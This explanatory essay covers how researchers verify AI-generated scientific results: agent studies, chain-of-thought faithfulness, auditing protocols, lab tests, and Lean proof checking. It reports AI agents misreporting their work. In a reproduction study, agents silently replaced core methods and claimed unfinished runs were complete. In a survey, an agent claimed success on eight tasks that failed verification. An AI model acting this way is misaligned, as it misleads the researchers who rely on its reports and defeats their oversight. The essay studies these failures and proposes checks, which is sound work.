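early fraction = photons arriving within 1 nanosecond of the first ÷ all photons in the event

At 10 metres it averages about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, and it also separates them at 20 metres. At 25 metres only about four photons arrive per event, so the 50 events in each simulation are too few to show reliably whether it still does. The main alternative is the standard deviation of the arrival times, which is nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres. It is larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres, where a few late photons dominate it.

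Eulig gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6 five times with each of four prompts, and to two versions of Gemini 2.5 once with each prompt. The last two columns count the runs in which a result held up on its own data, but the agent defended it with a mechanism that the data contradicted or a general claim that the data didn't support.

| Prompt | What the agent received besides the simulator | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 |
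|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question alone | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | The question and five required steps, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Two background claims, one partly true and one false | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The totals are 4 of 20 and 3 of 8. An earlier abstract gives 4 of 8 for Gemini. In the fuller version, Eulig classes one Gemini run under prompt A as a plain failure because the result was wrong. The agent claimed that its measure separated the particles almost completely at 10 metres, but its data gave a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

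The three Claude runs under prompt A all made the same mistake. Each agent correctly recognized that early light matters, but it counted the photons in the first 20 to 25 per cent of each event's duration, whereas the good measure uses a fixed nanosecond. Two invented events illustrate the problem. In a muon event with ten photons, four arrive in the first nanosecond, a fifth at 4 nanoseconds, and the rest between 8 and 24. In an electron event with 100 photons, 15 arrive in the first nanosecond, 95 have arrived by 20 nanoseconds, and the last arrives at 80.

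| Measure | Muon event | Electron event |
|---|---|---|
| Share within 1 nanosecond | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Share in the first quarter of the event | 0.50 (first 6 nanoseconds) | 0.95 (first 20 nanoseconds) |

The muon has the sharper start, but the agents' measure is higher for the electron because an event with many photons is more likely to include a very late one, which stretches the event's duration. In the real runs at 10 metres, electron events had a median of 114 photons and muon events 14, and the measure averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. At 25 metres, where both particles leave about four photons, it was 0.51 for each. The agents had found an indirect way of counting photons, but they explained it by saying that the electron's compact shower concentrates light at the leading edge.

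All three agents noticed that their measure got worse with distance and limited their claims accordingly, but they still gave a false explanation of why it works. Eulig reads the explanations as claims about the underlying timing, which seems fair for a method of identifying particles. Another annotator might have been more lenient, on the grounds that "early" is vague and electrons do have more early light by the agents' own definition. Eulig was the only annotator and classified the runs after they had finished.

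The Claude run under prompt D is the clearest case of an agent handling evidence well at one step and badly a few steps later. The prompt falsely suggested that electrons would have the higher early fraction. The agent checked this against its data and correctly rejected it, as did the other four. It then chose the spread as its best measure, on the grounds that a muon's geometry produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons.

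Some of Claude's improvement to zero under prompt B came from agents offering no explanation. Four of its five agents gave up on timing and distinguished the particles by the number of photons or by a statistical classifier, and Eulig doesn't count a run as having a wrong mechanism if the agent offers none for its final measure. Under prompt C, where the agents had the formula, all five calculated the early fraction correctly and noted that it became unreliable at 25 metres. Eulig concludes that such agents are reliable tools but not yet reliable co-authors.

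### The regime-shift check

Eulig proposes a simple way to catch such claims before anyone accepts them:

1. Find the agent's explanation of why its measure works.
2. Turn it into a prediction about which particle should score higher in a neighbouring regime, such as another distance, that the agent didn't use to support the claim.
3. Look up the data for that regime, or run one more simulation.
4. If the prediction fails, send the claim to a person for review.

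This check caught four of the seven cases, the Claude run under prompt D and all three Gemini runs. In each of the four, the agent's own results already contained the contradiction. The check missed the other three, where the agents had limited their claims. For those, Eulig recalculated the true early fraction from the agents' data and found muons ahead of electrons. This second check requires someone to know the right measure in advance, so it is of little use for a real discovery.

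The result of seven out of seven is weaker than it sounds because Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs. The checks can also raise false alarms. The early fraction is a sound measure, but at 25 metres the expected ordering failed in 11 of 26 individual runs because there were so few photons. A regime-shift check at that distance would have flagged a correct mechanism about 40 per cent of the time. This problem affects one of the four successes, in which a Gemini agent claimed that muons always have the larger spread. Its run at 25 metres contradicted the claim, but the predicted ordering returned when Eulig pooled the data from many runs. The agent was still wrong to call its measure robust when its own data contradicted it. A better version of the check would require enough data for the prediction to fail clearly.

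The drug company's chemists could check the agent's explanation about tight packing by making some of the twisted compounds and measuring whether they dissolve better. Eulig notes that passing such a check wouldn't prove an explanation right.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the process

Eulig classified the runs by what the agents wrote in their final reports. At one point Eulig describes this text as a faithful reflection of the agent's actual inference, but acknowledges in the limitations that nobody verified this. Whether the reports are faithful matters a great deal for learning how an agent reached its result, but not for the regime-shift check, because a false claim about muons is false however the agent arrived at it.

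The same difficulty affects a study of abstract puzzles by Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, who compared models' correct answers with the rules the models stated. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models could do very well on such puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. In a hypothetical puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the smallest shape, which is blue in every grid. A model that removes the blue shape answers correctly, and asking for its rule exposes the shortcut only if the model follows the rule it states. It might have removed the smallest shape but described its rule incorrectly. A new grid with a small red shape and a large blue one would show which rule the model follows.

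Subbarao Kambhampati doubts that the steps a model writes out describe reasoning, and he calls them "mumblings". His group found that wrong or irrelevant steps did not harm a model's performance. His working hypothesis is that a model retrieves something close to an answer from its training material, and that the written steps help the way muttering related words can jog a person's memory. In a lecture that Science News describes, he compared someone reading the steps to a fitness trainer on the telephone who hears the right grunts but can't tell whether anyone is doing the crunches.

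Other findings in the Quanta Magazine essay support the same conclusion. Kambhampati's group trained a model only on correct reasoning, and it still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. A team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps some open models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. The remaining 40 to 70 per cent did affect the answers.

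Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of this criticism. He thinks an earlier study by Apple researchers, in which reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became complex enough, is wrong. He attributes the failures to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He also says that the models reason as a human would, and that anyone can see this in the chain of thought OpenAI released with its 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a well-known question in mathematics. The released text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI has not published the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since it introduced them in 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic also keep theirs private.

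Bubeck and Kambhampati are partly arguing about different things. Bubeck has a strong case that the newest models can solve very hard problems, which Kambhampati doesn't deny. But Claude also got the sum right when it gave a doubtful account of carrying the 1, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model's explanation is accurate. Kambhampati's evidence is more relevant to whether written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. However, much of the published work uses smaller open models, and outsiders can't repeat it on the leading commercial ones while the raw text stays private. The question is still open for those commercial models, so their written reasoning shouldn't count as evidence of the process without further testing.

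Agents make such a test easier, because someone can change what a tool returns and see whether the conclusion changes. If the chemists' agent relied on its measurements, it should drop its explanation when they replay the run with the solubilities of the flat and twisted compounds swapped. Science News describes a similar informal experiment, in which a YouTuber asked chatbots what would happen if he held a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. They predicted that the free end would drop. He then showed them live video of himself easily holding the pen level with one hand, and ChatGPT replied that it had seen the pen rotate as expected. This is only an anecdote, but it requires no assumption about what the chatbot's words reveal, because it shows ChatGPT keeping its answer after the evidence changed.

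### Agents that replace the method

The code an agent runs is better evidence than its account of that code. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 attempts by agents to reproduce published machine learning work. In one, the agent had to build a system that finds relevant documents and writes an answer with a neural network. The network wouldn't run, so the agent replaced it with an exact string lookup, and the scores still came out as expected. In another, a download failed, so the agent trained a model from scratch instead of using the pretrained one the experiment required, which made the comparison meaningless.

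Thirteen of the 30 runs had no problems identified. In five, the agent had replaced or removed the core method, and in six it had changed the experiment without disclosing it, for example by training for less time. Sixteen runs stopped early while claiming to be complete. The categories overlap and vary in seriousness, and one covers only correct numbers saved under the wrong name. The proportions are rough because Yu and colleagues classified the runs with their own auditing tool and don't make clear in the main text which system produced them. The lookup example doesn't depend on these proportions. Its scores looked like those of a successful reproduction, but anyone who read the code could see that it wasn't one.

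Their tool compares the program's structure with that of the published method, and the experiment with a list of requirements written beforehand. *rTaste* (2026), a test of agents' research judgement, uses a similar safeguard. One agent registers an experiment in advance, a separate model implements it, and the evaluation then runs on a fresh machine. An auditor compares the result with the registration, and is told that a successful run alone doesn't show that the registered experiment was carried out. A null result doesn't count as a fault, because an agent that expects a penalty for negative findings has a reason to avoid them.

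Auditing a long trace is difficult even when the trace is complete. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers deliberately inflated some claims in completed projects and asked other agents to find them. In one case, the evidence was in the trace but scattered across separate experiments, and no single record connected it. In another, the auditors caught an inflated score only seven times out of nine.

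### Protocols for recording beliefs

One remedy for scattered evidence is to make the agent keep better records. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which gives every hypothesis its own file. The agent enters the hypothesis with a probability that it is true and a prediction that could test it. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence and a written reason, and nobody can delete an entry. The software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below.

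For example, the agent lowered the probability of one hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16 after a piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, it treated that evidence as nearly three times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A chemist reading the file can ask whether that was reasonable, which would be hard to do with a long stretch of ordinary text.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on questions about crystals. A fixed machine-learning model estimates the energy of any arrangement of atoms, and the agent has to find out which crystal structure has the lowest estimated energy for each compound in a family, and why. They compared three runs with the protocol and three by an agent that made and revised plans, all with the same language model and computing tools. Of the planning agent's recorded steps, 83 per cent were tests and none were belief updates. With the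 protocol, 78 per cent of the moves that followed evidence were belief updates.

Much of this difference comes from how the researchers counted steps. When an agent used the protocol's tool for attaching evidence and entered a new probability, the software automatically counted a belief update. The planning agent had no such tool, so its updates counted only if a language model recognised them in its ordinary text. It may have updated its beliefs several times without stating this in a form that was counted. Takahara and Mizoguchi didn't compare the quality of the two agents' answers, so their experiment shows a better record but not whether the reasoning improved.

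The agent judges whether its own evidence is trustworthy and chooses the new probability, so it could reach a conclusion first and fill in the numbers afterwards. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was eventually supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have been confident only when this was justified, or may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured hard enough. This matters for the main conclusions because hypotheses made by merging earlier ones started at an average of 0.81. The agents did test their final rules by predicting the structures of compounds they hadn't yet examined. This is a real test, but the compounds came from the same families.

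Evidence from other protocols is mixed. Eulig's prompt B required agents to write about what could be wrong, but both Gemini agents still defended false mechanisms. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Its claims matched the verified results only after the system's designers built in checks that the agent couldn't skip. This suggests that a protocol helps most when something other than the agent decides whether a step has succeeded. Takahara and Mizoguchi propose replacing the agent's approval of its own evidence with automatic checks or an independent auditor.

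Language models also differ in how well they use such a protocol. On one of the crystal questions, GPT-5.5 proposed about 15 hypotheses per run and settled all of them, while the older GPT-4.1 proposed about four. In one run, GPT-4.1 entered three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached the results to any of them.

A fairer test of whether the protocol improves reasoning would use a simulated world with a known law. Researchers could suggest an attractive but false hypothesis to agents with and without the protocol, make sure both groups could find the evidence against it, and count how often each group rejected it and found the true law. If the agents with the protocol did so more often, the protocol would have improved their reasoning, regardless of what their files looked like.

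## Results confirmed by laboratories and formal proof

The drug company's chemists can make the flat compounds and see whether they dissolve. The result doesn't depend on the agent's records or honesty, or on the model's accuracy. Checking a mathematical proof with a separate program has the same advantage. Both are strong forms of validation, but people can easily think they confirm more than they do.

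### What a successful experiment establishes

Suppose the agent predicts that a flat compound will barely dissolve in water because its molecules pack tightly. The chemists make the compound, stir it into water and find that most of it stays at the bottom. This confirms that the compound barely dissolves, but it is much weaker evidence of tight packing, because the same would happen if water attracted the molecules only weakly.

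To test the mechanism, the chemists have to change the crystal without changing the molecules. They can often do this by melting a compound and cooling it so fast that the molecules solidify in a disordered arrangement, as in glass. Water attracts the molecules as strongly as before, but they no longer have to be pulled out of a crystal. If tight packing is the obstacle, the glassy form should dissolve much better, at least until it starts to crystallise again. Most compounds dissolve somewhat better in this form, so the chemists should check whether the flat ones improve more than the familiar ones.

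Neither experiment shows how the agent arrived at its prediction, and that still matters when the chemists decide how much to trust its next prediction before testing it.

### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose, criticise and rank research hypotheses. In one well-known test, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question they had already answered in unpublished experiments. The question was how one family of mobile genetic elements, called cf-PICIs, had got into so many species of bacteria. These stretches of DNA can build a protein shell to travel in, but they can't build the tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. They take their tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and a phage's tail usually fits only a narrow range of hosts.

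The experiments had shown that bacteria release the shells without tails. The shells then pick up tails from various phages, and the type of tail determines which species the DNA can enter. After two days, the co-scientist returned a ranked list of hypotheses. The first was that the elements widen their range by using the tails of different phages.

The laboratory evidence supports both the result and the mechanism, because the researchers could compare particles with different tails. It doesn't show how the co-scientist reached its conclusion. New Scientist reported that the material given to the system included the team's 2023 paper, whose title already said that these elements steal phage tails to spread. When the researchers wrote that paper, they thought the elements could use only tails made inside the same cell. Penadés told the magazine that everything the system needed had been published,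 though in separate pieces.

Combining the pieces was still useful, since the team had needed years of laboratory work to reach the same idea. But it was a smaller step than answering the question without them. Google and the Imperial team could measure the size of that step by asking the question again without the 2023 paper, or by giving the same reading to microbiologists who hadn't heard the answer and counting how many proposed it.

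### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic made a larger claim in September 2026, when its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credited Claude with discovering a novel enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents collected more than 200,000 possible examples, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed those to around twenty.

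An agent noticed a series of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes. They resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports Anthropic's view that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and an accompanying protein as parts of a larger system, which the company named ART.

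Anthropic's scientists then looked at data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had infected bacteria with a phage that carries ART. The repeats had produced many small RNAs. When the scientists put the repeats into *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, small RNAs appeared again.

| Claim about ART | Evidence Anthropic presented |
|---|---|
| The repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene | The DNA sequences show it |
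| Bacteria make small RNAs from the repeats | Data from the infected bacteria and from *E. coli* |
| The enzyme is active | None yet |
| The enzyme uses the small RNAs to make DNA | None yet |
| The system edits genes | None yet |

The experiments confirm the modest result that cells transcribe these repeats. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspects a new gene-editing mechanism. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who called the results very interesting but said that they neither demonstrate gene editing nor show the mechanism. Nobody yet knows what ART does, so biologists have no effect to explain yet. Once they find one, they could disable the enzyme and see whether the effect disappears. They could also change the repeats' sequence and see whether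 the system acts on a different target, which would test Anthropic's suggestion that ART may be programmable.

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he found the enzymes in 2022, and his group used the same 2022 data to identify the small RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He had worked with Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts about the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to those conversations.

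If Mestre is right about the overlap, the result becomes more credible, because a second group saw the same thing. The dispute is about how the agent found the repeats. If it spotted them by comparing thousands of sequences, it might well find something in the next database, but it would be much less likely to if it recognised them from a draft in its training data, because it would already have seen the answer.

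Anthropic could provide some evidence by asking the same model about the DNA around this gene without giving it the database, as Huang and colleagues did when they asked models to recite physical laws without data. If the model described the repeats, it would have to be remembering them. If it didn't, that would count somewhat against Mestre's suspicion, although a model can be influenced by something it can't recite.

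### DeepMind's predicted crystals

In materials science, the argument has been about what counts as a discovery. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found more than two million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 seemed stable enough to be worth making. La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor* reports that the company called this equivalent to nearly 800 years of knowledge.

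A crystal counts as stable if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds. Amil Merchant and colleagues, who built the GNoME neural network, checked this with a standard quantum-mechanical calculation. The calculation is independent of the network but still theoretical, and a compound that passes may be impossible to make.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, examined a random sample of the structures. They wrote in *Chemistry of Materials* that they had yet to find any genuinely novel compounds, and that many were simple adaptations of known ones. They thought chemists needed to analyze the output more closely, though they did not reject the method. DeepMind replied that it had checked every compound for novelty. It added that it makes no sense to dismiss a structure for looking familiar, because many useful materials,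 from phone components to sunscreens, came from swapping a single atom.

The two sides mean different things by "new". DeepMind says it searched the existing databases, which can show that nobody has listed a structure before. Cheetham and Seshadri were looking for compounds that a chemist would not have thought of by replacing one element with a similar one. GNoME generated some of its candidates by making such replacements in known crystals, so their finding is not very surprising. DeepMind's reply fairly defends familiar-looking materials in general, but it doesn't show that any particular one of the 380,000 is useful.

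Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures by the time Merchant and colleagues published. For those compounds, the prediction that the crystal can exist was correct. The 736 are about one in 500 of the promising structures, but hardly anyone had tried to make the others, so this fraction doesn't measure how often the predictions fail.

### Selective reporting and hit rates

People tend to announce the predictions that worked. If a system makes 200 independent guesses, each with a 2 per cent chance of being right by luck, the chance of at least one success is 98 per cent. A press release about that success would look the same as one about a system that was right every time.

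Readers therefore need the hit rate, the share of tested predictions that succeeded, and a baseline to compare it with. If the drug company's model recommends 50 flat compounds and ten dissolve, the hit rate is 20 per cent. If only 4 per cent of randomly chosen flat compounds dissolve, the model's hit rate is five times that of random choice. But if the company's own chemists pick soluble compounds 18 per cent of the time, they would expect nine of 50 to dissolve, and the company could detect almost no benefit from the model. For ART, a useful baseline would be the number of the twenty or so finalists that a biologist with ordinary search software would have found in the same database.

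Merchant and colleagues did publish such a rate. In the first round, fewer than 6 per cent of the structures GNoME selected passed the energy calculation, and by the last round more than 80 per cent did. This is a good way to report progress, as long as readers remember that a hit is a structure that passed a calculation.

The developers also have to fix the list of predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, recommends testing models on future data, because they learn from past data and scientists use them on later problems. Mihai (2026), in *AI Is Changing Science*, reports that Jumper also wants to know what was in the training set and whether the test resembles the way scientists will use the model. AlphaFold became well known through a contest of this kind, in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have measured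 but not yet published, so nobody could drop the failures afterwards. An excellent record in such a contest still doesn't establish how a model makes its predictions, as the experiments with altered binding pockets showed for AlphaFold 3.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic from earlier steps or a few basic axioms.

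Take the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. It is true for n = 0, since 6 divides 0. For the next number up, some algebra gives:

(n + 1)³ − (n + 1) = (n³ − n) + 3n(n + 1)

If 6 divides the first bracket on the right, it also divides the whole right side, because n(n + 1) is a product of two consecutive integers and so is even. The claim therefore holds for 1 because it holds for 0, for 2 because it holds for 1, and so on. In Lean, the author must also justify the algebra and the evenness, though automatic routines fill in many such steps. If someone wrote 2n(n + 1) by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof.

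The proof checker's kernel applies the same rules to a proof whether it comes from a professor or from a language model that has already failed a thousand times. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) states the principle that an error by the untrusted finder can make a check fail but can't make a false statement pass. Readers therefore don't need to know whether the process that produced the proof is reliable, which is what reliabilists ask about other methods. Selective reporting doesn't weaken the result either, because a checked proof, unlike an experiment, can't succeed by luck, however many failed attempts go unreported.

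Readers must still trust the kernel, which could contain a bug, so for important results people run separate checkers on the same proof. Lean also lets authors add extra axioms and use the keyword "sorry" to leave gaps in unfinished proofs. Reviewers can detect both by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean checks a proof of the statement in the file, but someone has to check that the statement is the intended one. In an invented example, an economist asks an AI system to prove that a household with income *a* and spending *b* never goes into debt, meaning a − b ≥ 0. The claim is false. But if the system declares *a* and *b* as natural numbers, Lean correctly accepts a one-line proof that doesn't rule out debt, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

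In a subtler example, Eigner and colleagues asked an AI agent to check the claim that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788. Lean proved that the maximum isn't exactly 37/100 and that it lies between 0.365 and 0.375. The claim is therefore false if its author meant exactly 0.37 and true if the author had rounded, and the proofs don't show which was meant. An agent that silently chose one reading would have reported either "proved" or "refuted" with equal confidence.

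For famous problems, experts can compare the formal statement with the accepted one. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and the formal proof has about 17 million lines. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement within a day. The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. This is about as good as such a check can be, because people had agreed on the statement before the proof existed.

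Checking OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, took more judgement. The company said in October 2026 that an unreleased model had proved the theory mathematically sound, the first half of another famous problem. Five outside physicists spent about two weeks assessing the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they confirmed that the formal version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. The physicists did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

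### A checked theorem with a different argument

The three questions about a scientific result also apply in mathematics. The result is the theorem, the stated mechanism is the written proof, which explains why the theorem is true, and the process is whatever the AI system did to find it. A Lean check can settle whether the theorem is true, and people often assume that it has also settled whether the written proof is correct.

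Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a short example to show that a successful check in Lean may not confirm the written proof. Their example is the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the original expression gives 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot instead used the right factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who saw only the written proof and the successful check would have believed a false argument.

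This happens because the AI system usually revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and the result counts as a success even if the system repaired or replaced the original argument.

Their main case is the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians have long wondered whether a smooth flow could break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that it could, and released a written proof and a Lean version. The proof applies a smooth external force to the fluid. The official description of the problem allows this, but someone comparing statements has to check such details.

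Bastounis and colleagues found that the two versions of the proof differ. At one point, the written proof has to bound a function that solves an equation, along with its derivatives, using the derivatives of another function F that appears in the equation. F is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Solving the equation can multiply a wave of frequency k by roughly k, and each derivative of F that the author can control supplies a factor of 1/k. The written proof uses four more derivatives of F than it needs to bound in the solution:

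k × 1/k⁴ = 1/k³

In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite because the power is greater than 2. The Lean version uses five extra derivatives and a sum of terms like 1/k⁴, which is also finite, but its bound is weaker because it assumes more about F. Elsewhere, Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean version proves a different bound on a pressure term, by a different method.

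The first discrepancy may not affect the main theorem, because F is smooth and so always has a fifth derivative. But a mathematician who wanted to use the stronger bound in other work couldn't cite the Lean check to support it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen says he thinks the code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

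Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. So no translator can be faithful for every possible text. This worst-case result doesn't show how often a good translator would fail on ordinary papers. There is some evidence that failures are common. Eigner and colleagues mention a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and produced many incorrectly formalised statements, although they don't give a rate.

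### Review and understanding of the Navier–Stokes proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, said the problem appeared to be solved but its review would take time. In late November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* still counted only one of the institute's seven prize problems, a different one, as solved. By then, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted a separate 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no external force. Part of the evidence, a numerical certificate, was still unreleased.

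In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed OpenAI's proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". The written proof is harder to learn from because it doesn't fully match the Lean version, so readers who get stuck can't always look up the corresponding step in the code.

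### Seven hundred manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger body of AI-generated mathematics. Eigner and colleagues count 719 manuscripts in 372 families, while The Next Web reported 722. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could have issues.

Well over half of the main results have no formal proof. For the rest, the check is good evidence that the formal statement is true, but readers still have to compare that statement with the manuscript. Few of these results are famous enough for a library to already contain an agreed statement.

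Hit rates matter again for the unformalised results, because an unchecked proof can be wrong. Referees could thoroughly check a random sample of these manuscripts and publish the share that were correct. If OpenAI recorded how often attempts to formalise a written proof exposed a serious error, readers could also estimate how many of the unformalised proofs have such errors. The estimate would be rough, because the results with Lean versions may have been the easier ones.

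### Where the Navier–Stokes proof came from

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for almost a year before OpenAI's announcement, and had used both Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, heavily. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) compares their account with OpenAI's. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, and all their drafts were in Codex. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved, and then set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, after about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

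Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and that the company did not answer when he asked again about training. He has stressed that he isn't accusing anyone. OpenAI says that nobody at the company, human or AI, saw the other team's work before publication. It first said that anonymised data from its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule it out. Days later, it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the two months before the announcement could not have influenced the system. Those two months include the breakthrough, but the project had begun long before.

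The Lean check can't show whether the proof was copied or original, because the result would be the same either way. But the difference affects what people should expect of the model on a problem that nobody else is close to solving. The rumour matters even if no data leaked, because a team that hears a problem has just been solved knows that an all-out attempt is worth the cost. OpenAI put the cost of a similar effort for a customer at $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

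OpenAI could give outsiders better evidence by letting an independent group examine the training records, or by rerunning the attempt with a model whose training ended before the project began. Until a company does something like this, researchers have to decide whether to keep their unpublished work out of these tools. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes this as a core question of trust for AI-assisted science. Mestre is winding down the projects he ran with Claude and moving to other companies' models, whose training data he can't inspect either.

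## What researchers check now, and what standards would require

Many AI outputs in everyday research, such as data-cleaning scripts, will never get a laboratory test or a formal proof, because both take effort. Two studies from 2026 describe how researchers decide whether to use these outputs.

### How scientists check AI-written code

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty analysed 527 written accounts from a survey they ran in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent programming task, how they used an AI tool for it, and how they decided the output was acceptable. Nearly all worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and the largest group was students employed as research assistants. The team set aside 21 accounts that were too vague and labelled the other 506 with the checks they mentioned.

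| Check | Accounts mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 53% |
| Looking at the output | 23% |
| Reading the code | 19% |
| Looking at a graph | 16% |
| Using one's own knowledge or intuition | 11% |
| Consulting documentation or published work | 9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 8% |
| Asking the AI tool to explain | 3% |
| Running automated tests | 3% |
| Asking another person | 2% |
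| Calculating by hand | 1% |
| Asking a different AI tool | 0.4% |

O'Brien and colleagues think that bringing in something from outside the conversation with the AI tool matters more than making a check formal. Running the generated code, looking at its output and asking the same tool for an explanation add nothing from outside. A hand calculation, an older program that does the same job or a colleague's review gives the researcher an at least partly independent point of comparison.

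Suppose the drug company's chemists ask an AI tool for a script that converts solubilities from grams per litre to the logarithm of moles per litre. The script should divide each solubility by the compound's molar mass before taking the logarithm, but it doesn't. It still runs without an error, and the graph looks normal because the compounds have similar molar masses, so every point has moved by about the same amount. If the chemists ask the tool what the script does, it may describe the conversion they asked for. But a chemist could find the error by working out one value by hand. For a compound with a solubility of 3 grams per litre and a molar mass of 300 grams per mole, the answer should be log(0.01), or −2, but the script gives 0.48.

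Documentation, known results, other people and hand calculations come up 99 times in total, so at most a fifth of the accounts mention any of them. A scientist's own knowledge is harder to classify because it comes from outside the conversation but helps least in unfamiliar areas, where people may most want an AI tool.

Some tasks don't need an outside check. Someone who asks for different colours on a bar chart can see whether they changed. Repairs to faulty code are more worrying. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, running the code was the only check. But an error message can disappear because the tool corrected a typing mistake or because it changed the analysis, and the accounts don't show which happened. A few respondents were much more careful. One made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on those first.

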